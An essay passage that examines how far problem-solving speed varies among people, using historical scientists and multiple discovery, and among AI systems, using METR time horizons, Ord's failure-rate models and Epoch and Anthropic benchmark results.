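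Familiarity with a project's code probably saves time the way recognition does in chess. According to research reviewed in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), people develop such recognition only where the same patterns recur and they soon find out whether they were right. Chess players, mathematicians and weather forecasters work under such conditions, but stockbrokers and parole officers mostly don't, and in fields like theirs experienced people may do little better than newcomers. Programmers can run their code and see whether it works, so we should expect experience to open wide gaps between them.

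### Complex jobs and test scores

The spread of output also depends on the job. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, combined measurements from many kinds of work and corrected them for measurement error, which makes workers look more different than they are, and for selective hiring, which makes them look more alike. The standard deviation of output was about 19 percent of the average in jobs of low complexity, 32 percent in jobs of medium complexity, and 48 percent in highly complex jobs, such as medicine and law. Output varied considerably more in sales jobs.

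If output is lognormal, these percentages imply that the best of a thousand workers produces about 3.4 times as much as the worst in the simplest jobs, 7.6 times as much in the middle group and 19 times as much in the most complex. The spread in the simplest jobs is close to the range that Wechsler found for single abilities, while the spread in the most complex jobs exceeds the tenfold difference that Shockley found in laboratories. We would expect a wider spread in complex jobs if they draw on more abilities whose effects multiply, but Hunter and colleagues' figures don't show that this is the reason.

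For some kinds of success, the differences are far greater. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of measures ranging from a day's sales to a career's citations, reports that the top 1 percent account for between 4 percent and over 80 percent of the total, depending on the field. With the spread that Hunter and colleagues found in complex jobs, the top 1 percent would produce only about 3 percent of the output. A share of 80 percent must therefore have some further cause, and the review's measures include things beyond the performer's control.

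Meta-analyses from the 1980s put the average correlation between mental test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance at about 0.5, after corrections for measurement error and selective hiring. If the same correlation holds for output, a worker in a highly complex job who is one standard deviation higher in ability than another produces more, on average, by 24 percent of the job's average output (0.5 times the standard deviation of output, which is 48 percent). The figure is 16 percent in a job of medium complexity and about 10 percent in a simple one. The last figure is probably too high, because test scores predict performance less well in simpler jobs. Supervisors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of output. If the true correlation between test scores and output were 0.3, the advantage in highly complex jobs would be 14 percent.

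These estimates give a rough value for the *k* in the modest version of the first claim, which says that people one standard deviation higher in ability finish in one *k*-th of the time. In complex work, *k* would be about 1.24, a time saving of about 19 percent, compared with 6 to 10 percent on reaction-time tasks. At that rate, two people would still need to be 24 standard deviations apart in ability for one to take an hour and the other a week. Even at a correlation of 0.5, three-quarters of the variance in performance is unrelated to test scores, so most of the very large gaps between individual workers must have other causes as well.

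Knowledge is one of them, but it partly depends on intelligence. *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, reports that general mental ability improves performance mainly by helping people learn what the job requires, and that it also helps them judge unfamiliar situations. A gap between two workers may therefore depend on when someone measures it. Suppose one programmer needs three months to learn a project's code and another needs six, and both are equally fast once they know it. In the fourth month, the first could finish a task in a fraction of the other's time, but after a year there would be no difference.

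## Famous scientists as evidence

Few workplace records cover the hardest problems or the most able people, so writers who believe in very large gaps often turn to the history of science, usually to Isaac Newton, Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Colleagues found each man's achievements almost incredible, and historians can check parts of the stories against dated letters and papers.

### Newton and the curve of fastest descent

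In June 1696 the Swiss mathematician Johann Bernoulli published a challenge in the journal *Acta Eruditorum* to find the curve along which a body slides in the shortest time from one point to a lower point not directly beneath it. The answer, known as the brachistochrone, is an upside-down cycloid, the path traced by a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. If the lower point is at the lowest point of the cycloid, a straight slope takes about 19 percent longer.

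According to one well-known story, Newton came home from the Royal Mint at four in the afternoon, very tired, and did not sleep until he had solved the brachistochrone problem at four in the morning. MacTutor's *The brachistochrone problem* credits the story to Newton's biographer John Conduitt, and Dunham's *The Challenge of the Brachistochrone* credits it to Conduitt's wife Catherine, who was Newton's niece. Either way, the story comes from Newton's family, and a letter he wrote to the president of the Royal Society on 30 January 1697 is better evidence. *Galileo, Bernoulli, Leibniz and Newton around the brachistochrone problem* (de Icaza Herrera, 1994) reports that Newton wrote that the challenge had reached him the day before. He enclosed solutions to the brachistochrone and to a second problem that Bernoulli had added. But only Newton's word supports the date of arrival, and the brachistochrone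 problem had already been in print for seven months.

Gottfried Leibniz may have been nearly as fast. According to *Leibniz and the Brachistochrone* (Knobloch, 2012), Bernoulli posted the problem to him from Groningen on 19 June 1696, and Leibniz sent the correct differential equation back from Hanover on 26 June. That week includes the letter's time in the post. Leibniz did not notice that his equation described a cycloid until Bernoulli told him.

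Johann Bernoulli's elder brother Jacob had a solution by late autumn. According to van Maanen's *Mathematics and Diplomacy* (2016), he claimed to have found it quickly once he took the problem up. The Marquis de l'Hôpital and Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus had solutions by the following May, which makes six solvers including Johann. *The Birth of Calculus* (2012), which takes Leibniz's side against Newton, adds that John Wallis, David Gregory and Pierre Varignon tried and failed. Those three therefore have no solving times to compare with Newton's.

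Newton also had hints and earlier results to work from. Bernoulli had announced that the answer was a curve well known to geometers, not a straight line, which left few candidates. Christiaan Huygens had published the geometry of the cycloid in 1673, along with proofs about how long bodies take to slide down it. De Icaza Herrera shows that a theorem Newton wrote in connection with the challenge rests on those proofs. Newton had also solved a problem of the same type ten years earlier in his *Principia*, where he looked for the solid shape that meets the least resistance moving through a fluid.

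Newton's answer, a few lines long, was to draw any cycloid that starts at the upper point, see where it crosses the straight line between the two points, and enlarge or shrink it until it crosses the line at the lower point. This works because all cycloids have the same shape. He gave no proof that the cycloid is the fastest curve, and no record of his method survives. The letter therefore shows that he had the right answer by 30 January, but not how much of the work he did that night.

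An earlier quarrel between the Bernoulli brothers would give an even larger ratio if Johann's account were accurate, but later archival work favours Jacob's. Jacob had found an equation for the shape of a sail filled with wind. Johann told Leibniz that Jacob had then been stuck for a year or more, while he himself had solved the equation on the spot and recognized the curve as that of a hanging chain. If Jacob was stuck for a year and Johann took an hour, the ratio would be almost 9,000. Jacob claimed in print that he had already known the answer and had only sent his brother the equation. Peiffer, in *Jacob Bernoulli, teacher and rival of his brother Johann*, traces many of the family's judgments of one another to this rivalry.

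### Einstein and Hilbert

In 1905, while working at the patent office in Bern, Einstein proposed that light comes in separate packets of energy, explained the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, set out the special theory of relativity, and derived *E = mc²*. The dates of the papers are undisputed, but how long he took to solve the problems is less clear. He later recalled that five or six weeks passed between the decisive idea of special relativity and the finished paper, but also that the theory came after ten years of reflection on a paradox he had noticed at sixteen. These two solving times for the same problem differ by a factor of about a hundred.

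Several others were working on the same questions. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had most of the equations of special relativity by the time Einstein submitted his paper, though they interpreted the equations differently from him. Marian Smoluchowski published his own theory of the jittering particles in 1906. Max Planck had introduced packets of energy in 1900 to explain the colours of light that hot objects give off, but he did not conclude that light itself consists of packets. Einstein was much more isolated in drawing that conclusion, and most physicists rejected it until experiments in 1923.

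Einstein and the mathematician David Hilbert both worked on the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, so their solving times can be compared directly. In 1907 Einstein had the theory's first idea, that a person in free fall feels no weight, and he presented the final equations on 25 November 1915. Hilbert turned to the problem after Einstein lectured on it in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and presented his own version on 20 November. Einstein took eight years, about 20 times as long as Hilbert, who took less than five months.

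Hilbert started from most of what Einstein had worked out, so nobody concludes from this that he was the abler physicist. Einstein had already decided that gravity was part of the geometry of space and time, that ten quantities at each point described it, and that the equations should ideally take the same form in any coordinates. Einstein had also lost years pursuing the wrong equations, a search Hilbert did not have to repeat. Einstein's notebook from 1912 and 1913 contains equations close to the final ones, but he dropped them because he believed they could not reproduce Newton's law of gravity where gravity is weak.

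Hilbert may not have reached the field equations before Einstein. In *Belated Decision in the Hilbert-Einstein Priority Dispute*, Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel (1997) examined the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, which are dated 6 December 1915. The proofs don't state the final field equations explicitly, and they include a restriction on coordinates that Hilbert removed before publication. Someone cut a piece out of one page, and critics argue that it could have contained the equations. Hilbert credited Einstein with the theory.

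That November, Einstein also calculated a small, long-unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit in about a week. Hilbert, a very able colleague, congratulated him and wished that he could calculate as fast, but he had mistaken preparation for speed. Einstein had done nearly the same calculation in 1913 with his friend Michele Besso, using an earlier version of the theory that gave the wrong number, so he mainly had to put the new equations into a method he already had.

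### Von Neumann's quickness

People qualified to judge left plenty of testimony about von Neumann's speed. George Pólya, who taught him in Zurich, called him the only student he was ever afraid of, because if Pólya described an unsolved problem in a lecture, von Neumann was liable to come up afterward with the solution. Eugene Wigner, who knew many of the great physicists of the century, thought none of them had as quick a mind, but that Einstein understood things more deeply and was more original. Stories about von Neumann, including the one about the puzzle of the fly and the bicycles, rarely record how long anyone else took.

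On 7 September 1930, at a conference in Königsberg, the logician Kurt Gödel announced that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements that nobody can prove or disprove within it. Von Neumann was in the audience and questioned him afterwards. On 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had found a consequence: nobody can prove such a system free of contradictions by using only the system itself. Von Neumann left the credit to Gödel, who had already found this and whose paper had reached the journal three days earlier.

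So von Neumann needed less than eleven weeks to reach one of the deepest results in logic, but he started from Gödel's first theorem and method, much as Hilbert worked from Einstein's ideas. Von Neumann had spent years on the foundations of mathematics, hoping to prove the consistency that Gödel's work put out of reach, and had missed what Gödel saw, though Gödel was not known for quickness.

George Dantzig's *Reminiscences about the Origins of Linear Programming* (1982) describes a faster response, by von Neumann. In 1947 Dantzig wanted a method for finding the best plan when resources are limited, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient, and he had found no mathematical theory of such problems. On 3 October he explained the problem to von Neumann, who at once lectured him on it for about an hour and a half. The lecture included the idea of duality, that each problem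 of this kind is paired with another that has the same optimal value.

Dantzig published his account decades later, but a paper von Neumann wrote on the subject in November 1947 supports it. Von Neumann told Dantzig that he was not working all this out on the spot. He had recently written a book on game theory, and he suspected that the two subjects were mathematically the same. He had proved the main theorem behind that suspicion in 1928, so part of his advantage over Dantzig that afternoon was that he had known the answer to a closely related question for 19 years.

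### Why the best stories mislead

People retell the times someone was astonishingly fast and forget the ordinary ones. That alone could produce a gap as large as an hour versus a week. Suppose two mathematicians are equally able, but luck affects how long each takes on any problem, so that about two-thirds of their solving times fall between a third of the usual time and three times it. If both work on the same thousand problems, and their times are lognormal and independent, each one's biggest win will typically be by a factor of about 150. Someone who heard only about that problem would wrongly conclude that the faster mathematician was far more able.

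People also keep repeating memorable remarks even when the evidence for them is doubtful. When Newton's unsigned solution arrived, Bernoulli supposedly said that he recognized the lion by its claw. Knobloch reports the remark as fact, while Dunham thinks it is probably a legend.

Even an accurate story may reflect a difference in tools rather than intelligence. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman explains how he got a reputation for solving integrals that people at MIT and Princeton could not. He had learned an unusual technique from an old calculus book, which gave him what he called a "different box of tools", and people brought him an integral only after the standard methods had failed. He therefore did not see most of the problems that the others would have solved faster.

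Einstein was also lucky to be born when he was, because by 1905 physicists had precise measurements that the accepted theories could not explain, and much of the mathematics that a new theory would need. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* draws conclusions about machines from his career and attributes his achievements to a small advantage in intelligence. One reader objects that, if so, there should have been many more such breakthroughs since, and suggests that the easier ones have already been made. Another replies that Einstein's advantage may have been creativity or a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas, which a larger number of clever people would not necessarily provide.

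Science also rewards being first, which can make a small lead look enormous. A researcher who finishes a proof in 50 weeks may have the theorem named after her, even if a rival finishes in 51. Suppose one of two rivals typically needs 20 percent more time than the other. The faster one wins about 91 races in 100 if luck usually changes each one's time by only about 10 percent, but only 55 if luck usually changes it by a factor of three. A long list of firsts may therefore reflect a modest but reliable advantage, and a single first is very weak evidence of an advantage.

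Scientists who come second in a race to a discovery sometimes still get credit. In *Scooped!*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) studied teams of biologists who had raced to work out the structure of the same protein. The second teams' papers received only about a fifth fewer citations than the winners'. The public, though, often forgets the second discoverer altogether.

### How long the world would have waited

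If several people often make the same discovery independently, losing any one of them would not have delayed it long. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* In one of the best known, Newton developed calculus in the 1660s, and Leibniz developed it independently in 1675 and published first, in 1684.

In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, Robert Merton (1961) reported on 264 cases he and Elinor Barber had studied in which more than one person made the same discovery. Two people made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, and more than three in the rest. About 20 percent of the repeated discoveries came within a year of each other, but 34 percent were ten years or more apart. So even when a second person is known to have made a discovery, the wait without the first could have been long.

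Collections like these leave out discoveries that only one person made, and chance could produce much of the pattern. If each discovery within reach has an average of 0.85 independent finders in some period, which matches Merton's ratio of triple to double discoveries, and the number of finders follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for chance events, then 43 percent of those discoveries will have no finder, 36 percent will have one, and 21 percent will have two or more. Nearly two-thirds of the discoveries that are made would then depend on a single person. The model fails for discoveries with the most finders, predicting fewer than one case with six finders where Merton counted eight, evidently because some ideas were much easier to find than others.

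Merton thought genius was real even though different scientists sometimes make the same discovery. He examined 400 papers by the physicist Lord Kelvin and found at least 32 discoveries that others had also made. About thirty other people shared in those discoveries, including some of the leading scientists of the age. Merton concluded that a great scientist does alone what would otherwise take many others. That is a large difference in output, though not necessarily in speed on any one problem.

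Without these scientists, the likely delays would have varied greatly. The brachistochrone problem would have been solved just as soon without Newton. Without Einstein, the theory of Brownian motion would have come about a year later, and special relativity probably within a few years. Gödel would have published his second incompleteness theorem even if von Neumann had not thought of it. Light quanta might have had to wait for the 1923 experiments, which were hard to explain without them.

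Without Einstein, general relativity could have taken much longer. Hilbert's near-tie with him is not evidence against this, because Hilbert had learned the problem from Einstein. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström was developing a rival theory of gravity at the time, but it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. Einstein told his collaborator Leopold Infeld that special relativity had been ripe for discovery, but that he did not think general relativity had been. Even a delay of decades would not show how many times faster Einstein was than an equally determined physicist. Hardly anyone else was attempting a theory of that kind, so we don't know how long such a physicist would have needed.

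## What current AI systems show

Researchers can give an AI model the same problem many times, always from a fresh start, and vary how much time or computation it gets. We can't send Einstein back to 1907 to see whether he would find general relativity again, or how far he would get in half the time. With AI models, we can run such trials and see which of the three accounts of ability best fits the results: a faster mind, better steps or a missing capacity.

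### Difficulty measured in human hours

The best-known comparison between AI systems and people is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the measurement works. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to finish as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success *P* from the human time *t*:

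*P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)*

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model should complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't publish exact times, because they depend on the agent's setup and on which company runs the model. Running a model on faster hardware could shorten its solving times without changing which tasks it can do, so its horizon would stay the same.

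METR attributes much of the speed advantage to the fact that models take fewer actions. A model often writes a program in one go, while a person revises it repeatedly, and the model needs to look up less. Many models also write code faster than people do. In the formula *T = N / v*, then, *N* is smaller and *v* is larger for models.

METR (2026) published these horizons in January, after enlarging its collection of tasks from 170 to 228:

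| Model | Time horizon (minutes) | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 90 times as long as those GPT-4 completes half the time. This ratio compares the models' time horizons and doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 works 90 times as fast. It also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on METR's earlier collection of tasks, and is about 61 times on the new one. METR attributed most of such changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

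According to METR's January figures, time horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result for that model as "at least" 16 hours. METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of them, and the times for the rest are estimates.

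The people METR timed also had little background on each task, like a new employee or a freelancer. METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers suggests that people who already know a project would finish the same work several times faster, so every time horizon would be shorter if it were measured against them.

### A failure rate for each hour of work

Why should a model that can do an eight-hour task fail at a 16-hour one, if the second is just two days' work in a row? Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. For each minute of work, measured in human time, an agent has a fixed chance of making a mistake that ruins the task. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

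*P = 2^(−t / h)*

The time horizon *h* is now a half-life, so an agent with a two-hour horizon completes half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its horizon, and 99 percent of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. That ratio is about a quarter rather than a third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

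An agent that can check its work only at the end has to start again after each failure, as in the earlier example of hidden mistakes. In Ord's model, an agent with half-life *h* needs 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts on average to complete a task of length *t*. On a four-hour task, an agent with a half-life of two hours needs four attempts and one with a half-life of four hours needs two. On a 40-hour task, the first needs about a million attempts and the second about a thousand. If both work at the same speed, the ratio of their solving times grows from 2 to about 1,000.

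Human success rates did not fit the curve for a constant failure rate. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, where that curve would give 0.4 percent. (Ord's paper gives 6.25 percent, but that figure comes from halving the chance of success each time task length doubles, whereas his model squares it.) People may be better at recovering from mistakes. But the data also mix people of different ability, and the most able would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

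In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption that AI agents fail at a constant rate during a task, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's results with a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate stays constant during a task if a number *k* is 1, falls if *k* is smaller and rises if it is larger. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people, so both seemed less likely to fail at any given moment the further they got into a task. Ord warned that forecasts of very high reliability remain deeply uncertain. The new curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but the new one puts the 99 percent horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 99 percent of the time, at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve gives.

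A falling failure rate could be an illusion, however, as Ord noted in his first paper. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a model gets through each hour's worth of work 90 percent of the time on easy tasks and 10 percent of the time on hard ones. It completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks, 41 percent of two-hour tasks and 33 percent of four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate would give 50, 25 and 6 percent. The model's failure rate on any given task never changes, but it seems to grow more reliable during long tasks because almost all the long tasks it completes are easy ones.

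Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of this kind, however precisely measured, can show that failure rates fall within a task. Repeated runs contain more information. In the example, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 41 percent of the time, as often as a single run of a two-hour task, because both require two hours of work. If the paired runs both succeed more often than the single two-hour run, the failure rate rises with length, and if less often, it falls.

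Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older records, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer records, it pointed to a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people. The test also relies on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the records, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every task length. A rising rate could mean that mistakes compound, or that a task twice as long for people is more than twice as hard for a model.

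### Trying again

Ord's calculation for a single task also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. Under that assumption, an agent with a 50 percent chance of solving each task at its horizon would solve 98 percent of them at least once in six attempts. But when METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the horizon METR first estimated for it, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

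Further attempts therefore solve fewer and fewer additional tasks. If GPT-5 has an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, one attempt solves 50 percent of all the tasks, two solve 58 percent and four solve 65 percent. The total could never exceed 67 percent, however many attempts were made. An agent also needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded, such as a test for the finished program, or it may throw away a correct answer.

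This consistency extends beyond GPT-5. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that a model's runs on a METR task either all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Runs launched together might agree for accidental reasons, such as a shared technical fault. Zhao checked for this and found no clear sign of it, though the check would usually have missed a weak effect.

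Results in hard mathematics are similar. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an older test of GPT-5 Pro by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, used 48 very difficult problems. The model solved six problems in each of two runs, but only eight different problems in total. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, the second run would have added about five new problems rather than two.

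This evidence fits the missing-capacity account better than the others. Near the limit of a model's ability, much of the variation is between tasks it can do reliably and tasks it keeps failing. A model that was merely slow would solve the failed tasks given enough time, unless METR's limits on time and computation stopped it too soon.

### What more time and money buy

Test-time compute is the computation an AI system uses while working on a problem, as opposed to during training. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems that METR published in 2024, was an early comparison of how people and AI systems benefit from more time on a problem. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, divided into several attempts of which only the best counted,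 the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

A difference in speed alone could not produce that crossover. If the agents had done what the experts did but ten times faster, they would have achieved in two hours what the experts achieved in 20, and they would have stayed ahead at every equal time limit for as long as more time helped. Instead, they made quick early gains and then gained less from each additional hour. The crossover shows that a comparison at a single time limit can be misleading, since the agents would have ranked first in a two-hour test and last in a 32-hour test. The hour at which people overtook them is now only of historical interest, because the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

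In September 2026, Epoch AI tested much stronger models on problems nobody had solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Paul Erdős's questions, chose 68 conjectures he considered especially difficult and interesting. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

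A version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released solved two problems, disproving problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proving problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

The results on problem 74 don't give a reliable ratio between the models' solving costs. Astra solved the problem in all six separate attempts, at an average cost of $159. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $300 budget without finding an answer, although its computation costs about half as much as Astra's. Sol might have finished for $350 or $350,000, or it might never have finished. Using the $300 limit as Sol's cost gives a ratio of about 2, but we can't use that figure to determine which of these is true.

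Adamczewski and Bloom accidentally tested a larger budget when they calculated Astra's costs using Sol's prices. Astra's unsuccessful attempts actually cost $545 to $572. In the same run, it disproved problem 1 for $405, which they left out of the official score. Nearly doubling the budget for each problem therefore raised the number of solutions from two to three.

They then made further attempts with Astra, often with more money or a different setup. Its record on the five problems it solved at least once was:

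| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, including roughly $20,000 for the official run. So, counting failed attempts, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each.

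These figures come closer than the children's puzzles did to showing the steep rise in solving time near the limit of a solver's ability, because nobody can guess a proof in Lean and the agent kept working until it found a proof or ran out of budget. Astra's solutions took an average of 11.5 hours on the two problems it solved every time and 43 hours on the three it solved only sometimes. The ratio of nearly 4 is rough, since there were only four solutions to the harder three problems and the setups varied, but both the missing-capacity account and the search account predict a difference in this direction.

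The record also shows how much luck affects a single solver's time. On problem 74, the same model needed 5 hours in one attempt and 19 in another. If two mathematicians had taken those times, we might have concluded that one was nearly four times as fast. Some of the difference may come from the changes in setup, and the six disproofs used three distinct arguments.

The 172 failures don't prove that those problems were beyond Astra. It made about three attempts at each, and a problem that it could solve one time in ten would remain unsolved after three attempts 73 percent of the time. At least some of the problems weren't beyond AI in general. According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. A count of solutions can't show how much of that gain came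 from a more capable model and how much from more computation.

Part of the expense had little to do with mathematical insight. When an OpenAI model solved another of Erdős's problems earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's library lacked. Astra may have found ideas that it did not have the budget to write out in Lean. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that finding solutions to ten open problems cost only about $2,000, before anyone prepared the manuscripts or the Lean proofs.

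That figure covers problems that OpenAI chose to announce, and nobody outside the company knows how many others the model tried. The stories about von Neumann have the same weakness. Adamczewski and Bloom designed their test to count failures as well as successes.

Astra disproved Erdős problem 1 in 27 hours, but there is no human solving time to compare with this because mathematicians never solved the problem. Erdős posed it in 1931, so it stayed open for 95 years, about 31,000 times as long as Astra took. That ratio doesn't compare working times, since nobody worked on the problem continuously for 95 years and nobody recorded the hours that mathematicians did spend on it.

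### Faster code, more copies and better choices

Anthropic reports a test that seems to give the missing comparison with people. The company gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

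The speedups of 52 for Mythos Preview and 4 for the researcher measure how much faster the finished code runs, so their ratio doesn't show that Mythos Preview works 13 times as fast as the researcher. To get a time ratio, we would need to know how long Mythos Preview took to reach a speedup of 4, or how long the researcher would take to reach 52.

It is unclear how long a human researcher would need to reach a 52-fold speedup. If the researcher found improvements at a steady pace, and each multiplied the speed by the same factor, a 52-fold speedup would take 2.85 times as long as a 4-fold one, or about 11 to 23 hours. If the later improvements depended on an idea the researcher never had, the researcher would never reach it. The 13-fold gap between the two speedups could therefore mean that the researcher needs about three times as long, or that the researcher lacks an ability the larger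 speedup requires.

Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that nobody should expect such gains in real training. The company also ran the test on its own models and reported the results itself. The test is still a useful comparison between models on a fixed problem. The later model found far better code than the earlier one, and a faster version of Opus 4 would not necessarily have found it.

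In one of Anthropic's examples, tens of thousands of training jobs had begun to crash after a routine upgrade. Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company estimates that this would normally take two to three days. If those are eight-hour days, Claude was about 8 to 12 times as fast. This is a single success that the company selected, and the human time is an estimate.

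More copies can also shorten the wait for an answer. In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, then scored each method by the share of that gap it closed. Two people closed about 23 percent in roughly a week. A group of agents working in parallel closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, with about $18,000 of computation.

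If each of the two people worked a 40-hour week, they worked about 80 hours in total, a tenth of the agents' total. Per hour of work, they closed more of the gap than the agents did, although the last part of the gap was probably the hardest. So the experiment shows that many agents who shared their findings could get further than the people did on a problem where they could test many ideas at once, but not that each agent thought faster than a person. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning methods did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

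Thorndike's point about hiring several slow workers to replace a fast one also applies to running copies of an AI system. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each take one. It contrasts them with debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Extra copies save much less time on that kind of work.

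Better choices are the hardest of these advantages to measure. Anthropic tried to do so using real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked out 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

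The test favours the models because it included only cases where a person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20 percent of the time. A model might save days of work by steering a researcher away from a dead end, but it would waste some of that time if it also replaced good moves with worse ones. Nobody followed up the models' proposals to see where they led, so these percentages can't be converted into hours saved.

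## Whether the human range predicts anything about abler machines

No test of current systems can show how fast a far abler machine would solve problems, so many writers extrapolate from the differences among people. Their argument has four steps:

1. Healthy human brains all have nearly the same design.
2. People's achievements nevertheless differ enormously.
3. Small differences between brains must therefore have large effects on achievement.
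4. A machine slightly better than the best human brain should therefore achieve far more than the best human.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps. The third assumes that the differences in achievement come mainly from the brain rather than training, timing or luck. The fourth assumes that the relation continues beyond the observed range.

### Yudkowsky's line

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, drew the best-known picture of the first step in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He wrote that people in everyday life imagine intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long stretch to their right. The village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, and Einstein's brain may differ by only a few minor genetic adjustments.

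Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. They may have had different quantities in mind. Yudkowsky's line measures how much brain designs differ. On a line that measured contributions to theoretical physics, the village idiot, the chimpanzee and the mouse would be together, because none of them has made any, and Einstein would be far away. Both lines can be accurate, and the extrapolation to machines relies on the contrast between them.

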